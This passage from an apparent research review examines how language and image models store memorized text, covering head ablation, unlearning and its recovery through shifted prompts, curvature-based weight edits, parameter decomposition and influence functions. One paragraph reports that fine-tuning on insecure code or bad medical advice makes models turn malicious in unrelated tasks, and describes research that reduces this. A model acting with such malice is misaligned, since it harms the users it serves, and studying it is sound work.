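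They also point out that 54% of the passages Stoehr and colleagues studied are computer code, whose strict syntax makes much of it predictable. The attention head Stoehr and colleagues found may therefore matter mainly for text the model guesses. The same could be true of the circuits Lasy and colleagues found, since many of their examples are formulaic biographies of athletes.

This doesn't settle where recalled text is stored. Dentan and colleagues looked only at attention, while the twin-model experiments suggest that MLP layers store much of it. They also did not ablate the layers, so their results show which layers help tell the groups apart but not which ones cause the recitation.

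They found no separate attention pattern for passages that the model had seen only a few times. Eichin and colleagues, who excluded code and repetitive text, did find a difference in how durable the memory of such passages was during training. Updates from other training data kept eroding the model's memory of passages with more than five copies, so repetition was necessary to maintain it. Memory of passages with at most five copies eroded much less. The two findings are compatible, because a model could retrieve both kinds of passage in the same way even if one memory is more durable. Some of the rare passages may also have had near-copies in the training data that an exact search would miss, and those would have helped to maintain the memory.

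If a model can guess a passage using its general abilities, the same model trained without that passage would produce it too, so the passage's memorization score in Feldman's sense would be close to zero. The model then has little memorized content to delete, and the only way to stop the output is to damage a general ability or block the text.

### Stopping a recitation without deleting the text

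If a recitation depends on shared units, removing those units can stop the recitation while much of the stored content remains in the model. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026) removed 729 of GPT2-XL's 1,200 attention heads, choosing heads that the model didn't need for predicting Wikipedia text. The number of passages that the model could recite for 32 tokens fell from 5,540 to 473, and its predictions on other Wikipedia text improved slightly. Removing a different set of 558 heads, chosen with another benchmark, reduced the number of passages to 1,133.

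So recitation is at least partly separable from general ability, as measured on the kind of text used to choose the heads. But the model may still store the passages. Before the removal, its top token led the runner-up by an average of 7.68 logits on memorized passages and 2.02 on other text. Afterwards the leads were 3.86 and 1.76. The model still treated the memorized passages differently, although its top token may no longer have been the right one. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that fewer recitations don't guarantee privacy, and that the MLP layers may retain the memory.

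Huang and colleagues tested whether unlearned passages could be recovered. They used three methods on GPT-Neo 125M, each meant to make it forget the 50 tokens that followed a 50-token prompt. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the passage. Sparse fine-tuning does the same but changes only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients. Neuron pruning removes 0.1% of the neurons. They then tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. Some started or ended at a different point in the text, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The table gives the average number of consecutive memorized tokens the model still produced, counting only the most successful prompt of each kind.

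| Method | Original prompt | Shifted prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 | 35 | 31 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 | 36 | 34 |
| Neuron pruning | 4 | 14 | 11 |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the altered prompts raised the share of passages that the model reproduced in full from 22% to 56%.

Part of the increase could come from the large number of attempts, and some of the shifted prompts revealed up to 20 tokens of the passage. Running the same prompts on a model that had never seen the passages would show how much these factors matter. In at least one case, though, guessing can't explain the result, so the text must still have been stored in the model's weights. The passage contained a code with 56 hexadecimal digits left to produce. After gradient ascent, the model garbled them when given the original prompt but produced all 56 when the prompt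 left out its first few characters.

Neuron pruning held up better, but the pruned model often responded to altered prompts with repetitive or broken text. One would expect this if some of the pruned neurons also helped to write ordinary text. A model that can't write coherently can't recite a passage either, even if the passage is still stored.

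## Sorting weights by how many inputs share them

Removing neurons can stop a model from reciting a text without deleting the text, partly because the same neuron may be used for both the stored text and ordinary writing. Directions in the weights may separate the two better. Weights that store one passage should matter for little besides that passage, whereas weights that handle grammar matter for almost all text. Ranking the directions in a weight matrix by how widely the model uses them would let a researcher delete the narrowly used ones without knowing what they store. Loss curvature provides such a ranking, but it puts some general mechanisms near the bottom.

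### Sharp for one input, flat on average

Loss curvature is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes, such as raising one weight twice as much as another. After training, the slope of the loss is close to zero in every direction, so for a small move of size t,

loss after the move ≈ loss before + ½ c t²

where c is the curvature. With c = 4, a move of 0.5 raises the loss by 0.5. With c = 0.04, it raises the loss by only 0.005.

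One can measure curvature on a single training example or on the average of many. Several earlier studies found sharp curvature at individual memorized examples. If a model gets an example right only because it has stored that exact example, a small disturbance can make it get the example wrong.

Sharpness is a less reliable guide to how strongly a model has memorized a particular example. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained image generators and measured how the loss curves as the image changes, rather than as the weights change. Average curvature over the training images rose as the generators came to copy them, but an individual image's curvature did not predict how often the generator copied it.

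Averaging over many examples reverses the relationship. Suppose a network handles 100 inputs with one direction that all of them use and 100 private directions that one input each uses:

| Direction | Curvature on an input that uses it | Inputs that use it | Average curvature over 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Each private one | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Each input's private direction is ten times as sharp as the shared direction for that input, but only a tenth as sharp when averaged over all 100 inputs, because it has no effect on the other 99.

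Deleting a flat direction can still do harm. If deleting a direction amounts to a move of size 1, deleting one private direction raises the average loss by only 0.05, but it raises the loss on one input by 5 and leaves the others unchanged. Deleting all 100 private directions raises the loss on every input by 5. Deleting them all has little effect on the average loss only if a small fraction of the inputs rely on private directions. If these 100 inputs were part of a collection of 10,000 and the rest had no private directions, deleting all 100 directions would raise the average loss by 0.05.

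Average curvature also combines two things, how many inputs use a direction and how sharply each depends on it. A direction that all 100 inputs use weakly, with a curvature of 0.1 each, has the same average as a private one. To tell them apart, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, computed a participation ratio:

share of inputs = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²)

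Here cᵢ is the curvature that input i contributes and n is the number of inputs. The ratio is 0.01 for a private direction and 1 for the weak direction that all the inputs use.

### Ranking and deleting parts of a weight matrix

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used average curvature to remove memorized text from language models. Size was an obstacle because a matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights, and a full table of how the loss curves for each pair of weights would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries.

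K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), first developed to speed up training, avoids this table. The loss gradient for a single weight is the activation entering that weight multiplied by the gradient at the output it feeds. K-FAC treats these two factors as independent, so it needs only one table for the activations and one for the gradients, with about 137 million entries in total for the same matrix.

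The procedure has four steps:

1. **Collect statistics.** Run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary training text. For each matrix, record the incoming activations a and the gradients g at its output, and average their products to get A = average of aaᵀ and G = average of ggᵀ. The gradients use tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so this step needs no labels.
2. **Find the main patterns.** Compute the eigenvectors of A and G. Those of A are patterns of incoming activity, and the eigenvalue μ of each is its average strength. Those of G are patterns in the output, and the eigenvalue λ of each indicates how sensitive the loss is to it.
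3. **Rank the components.** Each pairing of an output pattern u with an input pattern v gives a component of the weight matrix, which responds to v and writes u. Its estimated average curvature is λ × μ.
4. **Delete the low-ranked ones.** Keep components from the top until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero.

In a toy example where A has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four products are 36, 9, 4 and 1. They total 50, so a target of 60% requires 30. The first component meets this target with 36, so the edit deletes the other three.

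Before deleting anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether the low-ranked patterns are more active on memorized text. They studied OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training text is public. At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the lower half of the patterns was 23% more active on memorized passages than on other text, while the top tenth was 26% more active on other text. Both kinds of text still activated all parts of the ranking.

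### What the edit did to recitation

Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. They used half to choose settings and half for testing. A second test used 512 famous quotations, and the model had to supply the last eight tokens of each. They then edited three of the model's 32 layers, keeping 60% of the curvature in the two MLP matrices that determine how active each neuron is.

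They compared the edit with two others. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* proposed the first, BalancedSubnet, which learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a forget set but stays low on other text. They used the first half of the passages as its forget set. The second, singular value decomposition (SVD), ranks the components of a matrix by how much they contribute to the matrix itself, without using any text.

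| Edit to OLMo-2 7B | Test passages recited exactly | Test passages at least 75% matched | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 11.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Curvature (K-FAC) | 3.4% | 8.8% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 6.8% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A value of 19 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely tokens. The rise from 19.0 to 22.8 corresponds to a noticeable increase in loss, about 0.18 per token.

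The two methods differ most on the quotations, which weren't in any forget set. BalancedSubnet mainly suppressed text similar to what it had trained on, while the curvature edit suppressed memorized text more broadly. Which is better depends on the goal. A publisher who wants a model to forget 500 particular passages has no reason to make it forget Shakespeare too. Bernstein and colleagues likewise distinguish curvature edits from unlearning, because they can't delete chosen examples and spare others.

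The SVD result weakens the case that curvature is essential, since a ranking that uses no text did almost as well on the quotations and slightly better on the passages. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two rankings may largely agree, because a trained matrix may respond most strongly to the most common patterns of activity, but they did not test this directly. Curvature had a clearer advantage on quotations in the smaller OLMo-2 1B, where it left 27.7% intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD and 57.0% for BalancedSubnet. However, BalancedSubnet had the lowest perplexity of the three in that model, at 25.4 against 26.5 for the curvature edit.

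The edited 7B model could still continue some memorized text, such as the preamble to the US Constitution. When the researchers shifted where the prompt started or ended in the passage, as Huang and colleagues had done, the edited model's average recitation rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect further training to bring some back.

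### Image models and an exact check

Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier on ImageNet with 10% of the labels randomized, then edited its first and last MLP layers. The mislabeled images make it easier to tell what the edit removed, because each has a true label that a general mechanism could predict.

| | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given to mislabeled images | Accuracy on new images |
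|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Curvature edit | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| SVD edit | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

After the curvature edit, the network gave the mislabeled images their true labels almost as often as it labeled new images correctly. This fits the competition between true and memorized labels in the networks that Maini and colleagues studied. The edit also closed nearly half of the gap in accuracy on new images between this network and one trained on clean labels, which reached 77.2%. Stronger weight decay during training usually increased the difference between the components used for memorized images and those used for clean images.

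Bernstein and colleagues ran an independent test on smaller networks, where they could calculate each layer's curvature exactly instead of using K-FAC. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10. When they kept only the 45 sharpest directions in the first layer, accuracy on ordinary images stayed near its maximum, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, no cutoff separated the two groups.

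The participation ratios supported the private-directions explanation, but only for the noise images. The share of images contributing to a direction fell about tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Ordinary images contributed most to the sharp directions, and noise images contributed most to the flat ones. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the labels on real photographs, the mislabeled images contributed in the same proportion throughout the ranking, possibly because a mislabeled photo of a cat still looks like a cat and so contributes to most of the same directions as other cat photos.

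With mislabeled photographs, the result also depended on the images used to measure curvature. Using only clean images gave a ranking that separated the true task from the memorized labels. With the full training set, including the corrupted labels, the separation disappeared for edits to the whole network, though some individual layers still showed it. This is a practical problem because someone who could select only clean examples would already know which ones the network had memorized.

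Memorized examples may also share directions with each other. Bernstein and colleagues took noise images one at a time and deleted the nine directions to which the network was most sensitive on that image. Accuracy on the whole set of noise images fell from 100% to 75.6%. Doing the same for an ordinary image lowered test accuracy on ordinary images only from 84.3% to 83.1%. The network seems to classify each noise image partly with weights that handle noise images in general, so the numerical example with 100 fully private directions is too simple.

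In a simplified linear model, Bernstein and colleagues also worked out when the ranking confuses useful features with memorized noise. The model has d noise features, each with a variance of 1, and roughly m training examples to fit them. A useful feature stands out only if its variance exceeds

1 + √(d/m)

With 100 noise features and 400 examples, the threshold is 1.5. A useful feature with a variance of 1.3 is stronger than the noise features but still mixes with them, so deleting the low-ranked directions also removes some of the useful feature. The deletion can still improve the model if there is enough memorized noise to remove. If only a few labels are wrong, it is best to delete nothing.

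### Why arithmetic suffers

The language model lost more than recited text. Merullo and colleagues ran the edited OLMo-2 7B on a range of tasks and compared its scores with those of the original model:

| Task | Share of original performance retained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
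| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In mathematics, the edit mostly damaged the model's calculations. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 and 160 sheep, but then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Its score on multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, while its score on evaluating logical expressions such as "not true and false" rose from 76.4% to 81.2%.

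General damage to the model doesn't explain this well. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did, but it did less harm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The model solved 67.5% of them before editing, 61.0% after BalancedSubnet, and 44.7% after the curvature edit.

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may have memorized many arithmetic problems, or it may calculate with weights that few inputs use. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a shorter account of the same work, describes these as "memorization-heavy" parts of the model and compares them to the multiplication tables people memorize. But the ranking doesn't show which explanation is right, because a direction that helps with many unseen problems will still look flat if those problems are rare in the text.

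Llama3-8B has a neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the result of a small subtraction, and a similar neuron matters for 9% of those. It then matters for 9 tokens in 100,000, so averaging over all tokens dilutes its curvature about 11,000 times. The curvature edit could easily delete this neuron, even though it would help with any subtraction whose result falls in that range, including ones absent from training. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that rarely used directions could contain precise and sophisticated structure for arithmetic.

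Two experiments could help decide. The first is to edit the model and compare how much accuracy falls on problems that were common in the training text with how much it falls on problems that never appeared there. If the edit removed memorized answers, accuracy should fall more on the common problems. The second is to measure curvature again on text with much more arithmetic. Directions that many calculations share should move up the ranking, while a direction that stores the answer to one problem should stay near the bottom unless the text repeats that problem.

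Facts are the opposite case, because a model can't work out who runs a company and has to store the name. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation and found that the edit changed accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, by only a few points, but cut accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, by 78% relative to the original. They ranked the relations using approximate frequencies from an earlier model with different training data, so the trend is more reliable than the exact order. The trend fits the idea that the edit removes whatever only a few texts use. Here, much of what it removed was stored content that few people would want a model to lose.

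### Where to edit

The curvature edit's ranking can be computed without a forget set, but Merullo and colleagues needed known memorized passages to decide where to apply the edit. They tried combinations of up to three layers and thresholds from 60% to 90%, and kept the settings that best balanced suppressing recitation against general performance. They hope a better understanding will make this search unnecessary. For now, a researcher who has no examples of what a model memorized can't easily check whether she is editing the right layers.

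The best layers to edit in OLMo-2 7B were 23 to 25, fairly late in the network, but the Pythia models that Eichin and colleagues studied learn memorized passages mainly in the lower layers. These results don't directly conflict, because the models differ. It may also be that the late layers help turn a memory into output while earlier layers hold more of its content. If so, the edit would suppress the recitation but leave some of the content in place.

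*CrispEdit* (2026) restricts edits to low-curvature directions so that a model can take in new information without losing its general abilities, and *CurvDelta* (2026) applies the same restriction to both learning and unlearning. The drops in performance on arithmetic and rare facts suggest a risk in this approach. A change that hardly affects the average loss can still damage an ability that few texts use, unless the text used to measure curvature includes enough examples of it.

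### Splitting weights into components

Curvature gives each direction in weight space a single value averaged over inputs, so it doesn't show which inputs use that direction. Parameter decomposition, the approach of Braun and colleagues, tries to recover that information by splitting the weights into components chosen so that each input needs only a few.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made this cheaper by splitting each weight matrix into simple pieces:

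W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

As with the curvature components, each piece responds to one pattern v and writes another pattern u. But the patterns don't have to be at right angles, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. A second network learns to predict, for each input, how important each piece is on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays intact and one with importance 0 can be scaled down as far as zero. The output has to stay nearly the same despite this scaling, and a penalty keeps the importance values low.

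Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* why it isn't enough to test the output with all the unneeded components removed at once. A researcher could invent a separate component for every training example, each giving the right output when it is the only one switched on. The result would match the network perfectly on those examples while needing just one component for each, but it would be a made-up lookup table with no relation to how the network works. This table fails if the output must also stay correct when some of the supposedly unneeded components remain switched on, because the extra components interfere.

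Their adversarial version therefore searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage, in addition to trying random ones. They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, or 2.1%, at each position in the text. Allowing the method up to eight times as many pieces barely changed how many it used, which suggests that it was not creating ever narrower pieces to fit particular examples.

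The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping just the pieces with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss it had after about 12% of its training. Some of the pieces that the method marks as unneeded still matter. The worst combination of removals found in a 20-step search changed the model's predictions moderately, but the worst found in 320 steps made them almost unrelated to the original ones.

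The pieces support precise edits. Bushnaq and colleagues found one that was active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, and changed its output so that the model would complete the emoticon as a surprised face. They compared this manual edit with training small add-on matrices to do the same. With ten training examples, the matrices had fewer side effects than the manual edit close to the emoticon, but more on text in general. With 947 examples, they had fewer in both places. The researchers say they picked a favorable case.

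This is still weak evidence about memorized content. Their detailed examples concern pronouns, closing brackets and emoticons, which a model can handle with general rules. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the stochastic version to GPT-2 small and found pieces for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". A piece for golf could help the model recall stored facts about golfers or write about any golf tournament, including one held after training.

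The adversarial version also rewards pieces for being needed as rarely as possible, so it should find many narrow ones whether or not the network has memorized much. A more direct test would be to decompose two models that were trained identically, except that only one saw certain passages. If that model needed extra pieces for those passages and for nothing else, the extra pieces would be good candidates for a memorized lookup. If training on the passages instead changed pieces that both models used for ordinary text, that would be evidence of entanglement.

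Scale is another obstacle. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the adversarial version on one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and it picked out the odd one 20% of the time, no better than chance. Their own method, which ties each piece to a feature in the network's activations, scored 62%, and they also applied it to a matrix in the larger Qwen-3-8B. But their method drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, which guarded against producing a lookup table that the network doesn't contain.

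## Which training examples produced the unit

A memorized lookup stores the answer to one question, so it should trace back to the few training documents that contain that answer. A general mechanism applies a procedure, so it should trace back to many documents that use the procedure on different material, and no single document should have much influence on it.

The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect documents. Feldman's memorization score is based on this test for single examples, but retraining a large language model once for every document would take too much compute. Researchers therefore try to use the finished model to estimate the result of retraining.

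### The influence formula

The most common estimate is an influence function, which gives the effect of counting one training document slightly more or less. For a document z and a measured quantity f, such as the log-probability the model gives to an answer, the influence is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- **∇L(z, θ)** is the gradient of the loss on z. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which training on z pulls the weights.
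- **H⁻¹** divides this pull by the loss curvature over the training data. In a sharp direction, the other documents hold the weights in place, so z moves them only a little. In a flat direction, z can move them a long way.
- **∇f(θ)** says how much f changes as each weight moves, which converts the movement into a change in the answer.

Suppose a document pulls the weights with a strength of 2 in each of two directions, one with a curvature of 4 and the other, flatter, with a curvature of 0.5. The weights move by 2/4 = 0.5 in the first direction and by 2/0.5 = 4 in the second. If f rises by 1 per unit of movement in the first direction and by 0.25 in the second, the influence is 0.5 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5, and the flatter direction contributes 1 of that. Directions that only a few inputs use are flat on average, so the formula works well for finding a document whose content the model stores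 in them.

Once every document has a score, one can ask how much of the total influence the top ten documents hold. In this invented case, both answers have a total of 6:

| Source of the answer | Top ten documents | All other documents | Share held by the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 | 83% |
| Procedure | 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 | 5,990 × 0.001 = 5.99 | 0.2% |

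Real scores separate the two much less neatly.

### Documents behind quotations, facts and calculations

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to apply the formula to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the curvature with a refined version of K-FAC and considered only the MLP weights. For most questions, they scored at least 10 million training passages. On their scale, a score of 1 means one more copy of a passage would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, making the answer about 2.7 times as likely.

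The researchers first had to show that the method could detect memorization. They chose six famous passages that the model could complete, including the Gettysburg Address and the opening of *Anna Karenina*. In each case, the 100 most influential training passages all contained nearly the same text as the famous passage. For ordinary answers from an AI assistant, they found no clear case of copying, and no single training passage accounted for most of the influence.

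Influence was still uneven, with the top 1% of passages accounting for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence in a 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the question. The top passages also resembled the question in different ways depending on the size of the model. One question was a word problem about a girl who sells hair clips to her friends. For an 810-million-parameter model, a highly influential passage came from a court case about the clips on an elevator cable. For a 52-billion-parameter model, one of the top passages worked step by step through a sum about numbers of friends. The smaller model seems to have drawn on text that shared a word with the question, and the larger one on text with a similar calculation.

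Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared facts and calculations. They scored 5 million documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line between two points.

If a model applies a procedure, a document that helps with one slope question should help with the others too. This held in three of the four combinations of model and task, where a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on another question of the same type. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such relationship. Questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning mostly showed no correlation either, so similar wording can't explain the result. Similar formatting of the steps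 explained some of it.

The content of the documents fits this account. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. The answer to a mathematical question appeared only twice in the smaller model and never in the larger one. This wasn't simply because the data lacked the answers, since a search found documents with the result of an intermediate step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but they ranked lower. For every slope question in the larger model, the top 100 documents included code or formulas for calculating a slope.

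But one result goes against the simple argument. In the larger model, the top documents accounted for more of the positive influence on mathematical questions than on factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that noise could be responsible, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question. Either way, the share held by the top ten documents is a poor test by itself. Checking whether the same documents matter for different questions is more informative.

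Even this correlation doesn't show what kind of procedure the model learned. A bag of heuristics like the one in Llama3-8B would produce the same correlation, because many of its rules apply to more than one problem. The scores also cover all the MLP layers together, so they don't show which units the documents shaped.

### Influence on a unit

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the formula to a single unit:

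I(z) = −∇ᵤf(θ)ᵀ Hᵤ⁻¹ ∇ᵤL(z, θ)

The subscript u means that only the unit's own weights count. The quantity f now measures how well the unit does its job, rather than something about an answer. For an induction head, which copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, f is how much the head's output directly raises the logit of the token to be copied, measured on repeated blocks of random tokens. Since the tokens are random, a stored phrase wouldn't help.

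The researchers tested the scores by retraining four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. In the smallest, the strongest induction head forms roughly between steps 1,000 and 2,000, while the model trains on about a million text samples. They took the 100,000 samples with the highest influence on the head and prevented the model from learning from them. The head then formed later or more weakly, whereas removing the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Adding extra copies of the influential samples made the head form sooner. Results were similar in the other models and for heads that attend to the previous token.

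The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples. In another test, the researchers masked a random 95% of the samples while the head was forming, and its score still rose. The model had trained normally before the masking began, so this doesn't show that 5% of the full training data would have been enough.

The 95% result rules out a lookup only if the stored text is rare. If a passage has ten copies, there is a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance that random masking removes all of them. If it has 10,000 copies, about 500 will remain, probably enough to memorize it. Three other findings are better evidence that induction heads are general mechanisms:

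- **The influential samples had little content in common.** They included XML, LaTeX, program code and a meaningless string of repeated letters. What they shared was repetition.
- **Other samples could take their place.** Influential samples from earlier or later in training worked when the researchers moved them into the period when the head was forming.
- **Artificial text worked too.** The researchers had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised the head's score by about 10% to 16% in the four models.

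The last finding best distinguishes a general mechanism from a memorized lookup. Text that never appeared in the original data can help build an induction head, but it could help build a lookup for a passage only if it contained that passage.

The top 10% of samples nevertheless accounted for up to half of the total influence on the induction head, so concentration again looks like a poor test. Watching one head is also not enough, because the interventions in the 160-million-parameter model weakened some heads while others grew stronger. If a unit fails to form after retraining, a researcher should check whether another unit now performs the same function before concluding that the mechanism depended on the missing data.

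Chen and colleagues retrained models only to study the two types of attention head, not a unit that stores memorized content. For learned features, they give only examples of influential text. Huang and colleagues came close to the missing experiment with twin models, one of which never saw certain passages and could not recite them. But they compared the models' outputs, not a particular unit.

In a full test, the researcher would insert a few passages into the training data and find the units that the model needs to recite them. The researcher would then retrain the model twice, once without the passages and once without an equal number of random texts. If the units are a lookup, the stored content should never appear in the first run, however long training continues, but it should appear in the second. The neurons themselves might still form in the first run and serve other functions.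 For example, the range neuron in the addition model of Du and colleagues would presumably still form if the false equation were missing from the training data, but without the exception for that equation.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) use a related method in *Concept Influence*. They compute each training example's influence on a direction in a model's activations that represents a trait, such as malice, because they argue that influence on a single answer favors text with similar wording. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures of ordinary and harmful examples, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Training on such harmful examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained again. On all four datasets, this reduced the model's malice more than removing the examples with the most influence on individual answers.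 A broad trait is very different from a stored passage, but the result supports measuring influence on the internal structure being studied.

### Where influence scores mislead

An influence score estimates the effect of a small change around the finished model, so Grosse and colleagues expect the method to miss some of what happens when a complex circuit forms. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring documents at checkpoints from when the head formed, and they tested the scores by retraining. Most studies of large models don't include a retraining test.

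In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on data that included sentences with a certain property, such as a reflexive pronoun, and another on the same data with every such sentence they could find removed. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, since its advantage presumably came from the removed sentences. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

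The results varied widely. For quantifiers after "there", as in "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top sentences had the property. For reflexive pronouns, the best method reached only 30%, although a simple search for shared words found sentences with reflexives every time. For facts, the best results were 35% in one collection of text and 26% in Wikipedia.

Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn that the pronoun should match the boy. With facts, the top sentences often mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France. For the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned just one name and 19% mentioned both. This makes it harder to recognize a lookup by its sources. A stored fact can appear to draw on a broad range of text because many sentences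 make its answer more familiar without stating the fact.

Another problem is that two models trained on the same data can differ because of random choices in training. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work showing that the effect of leaving out one document is very sensitive to these choices. They trained with only one random seed for each amount of data, so their percentages could also shift somewhat with a different seed.

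Single-document scores can also miss the effect of a group. Suppose the training data contains 100 copies of a passage, and any 20 are enough for the model to memorize it. Removing one copy has almost no effect, so each copy's influence score is close to zero, and so is the sum of the scores. Yet if all 100 were removed, the model would not memorize the passage. Ablation has the same problem when backup heads compensate for the head that was removed.

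Even when the copies keep some influence, they can make a lookup seem diffuse. In the table above, the ten documents behind the stored fact had a total influence of 5. If 1,000 copies shared that influence equally, each would have 0.005, and the top ten would hold less than 1% of the total. A researcher who looked only at that share would classify the fact as a procedure. If she counted all the copies as one source, that source would hold 83%.

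The famous quotations may be a real example. The top passage for the Gettysburg Address had an influence of 0.452, but the top passage for the *Anna Karenina* quotation had only 0.009. The Gettysburg completion was about five times as long, which probably explains part of the difference. Another possible reason is that the *Anna Karenina* sentence appears so often that one more copy has little effect. All the top 100 passages contained that sentence, so the low score doesn't mean that the model produced it from general principles.

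### Retraining on filtered text

Removing a whole category of text and retraining the model avoids some of these problems, because it measures the category's effect directly, without approximating curvature. But researchers have to decide in advance what to remove.

The best-known case is a rare English construction in which the singular "a" comes before a plural noun, as in "a beautiful five days". Sindlinger and colleagues describe how Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed the construction from the training text and found that models could still handle it, thanks to related constructions. A lookup cannot form without the examples it stores, so the unit for this construction, if there is one, must get at least part of its ability from other sentences.

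Oba and colleagues (2024), also cited in *Under the Influence*, found conflicting evidence when they inserted made-up words into the training text. Models learned to use the words correctly from direct examples but not from indirect ones. In some filtering studies, then, the models may have relied on word pairings that the filters missed.

The models that Sindlinger and colleagues trained also needed direct examples of some constructions. Words like "anymore" usually require a negation, so "I'm not playing anymore" is correct but "I'm playing anymore" is not. The largest model chose the correct sentence in 86% of pairs. When trained without such sentences, it scored 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This drop doesn't mean the model used a lookup, since a rule for a rare construction also depends on its examples as a group.

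Filtering had less effect on facts, contrary to what one might expect. The Wikipedia model originally got about 660 of 3,221 facts right. After the researchers removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, and many that mentioned only one, the retrained model lost 261 of those correct answers but kept about 400. Some of the 400 may have survived because the filter missed alternative names. Others may be good guesses, since the test was multiple choice and some answers are common.

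Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, combined filtering with influence functions so they didn't have to guess which related sentences matter. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in models with 67 million parameters, trained on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences by influence and set aside those that contained the phenomenon. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the total, and trained again.

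Removing the indirect evidence for a phenomenon from the training data lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences with similar lengths and word frequencies. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points and appeared for all 15 phenomena with each of five sets of starting weights, so chance differences between training runs are an unlikely explanation. Compared with the original model, removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the evidence for another phenomenon lowered it by 0.3.

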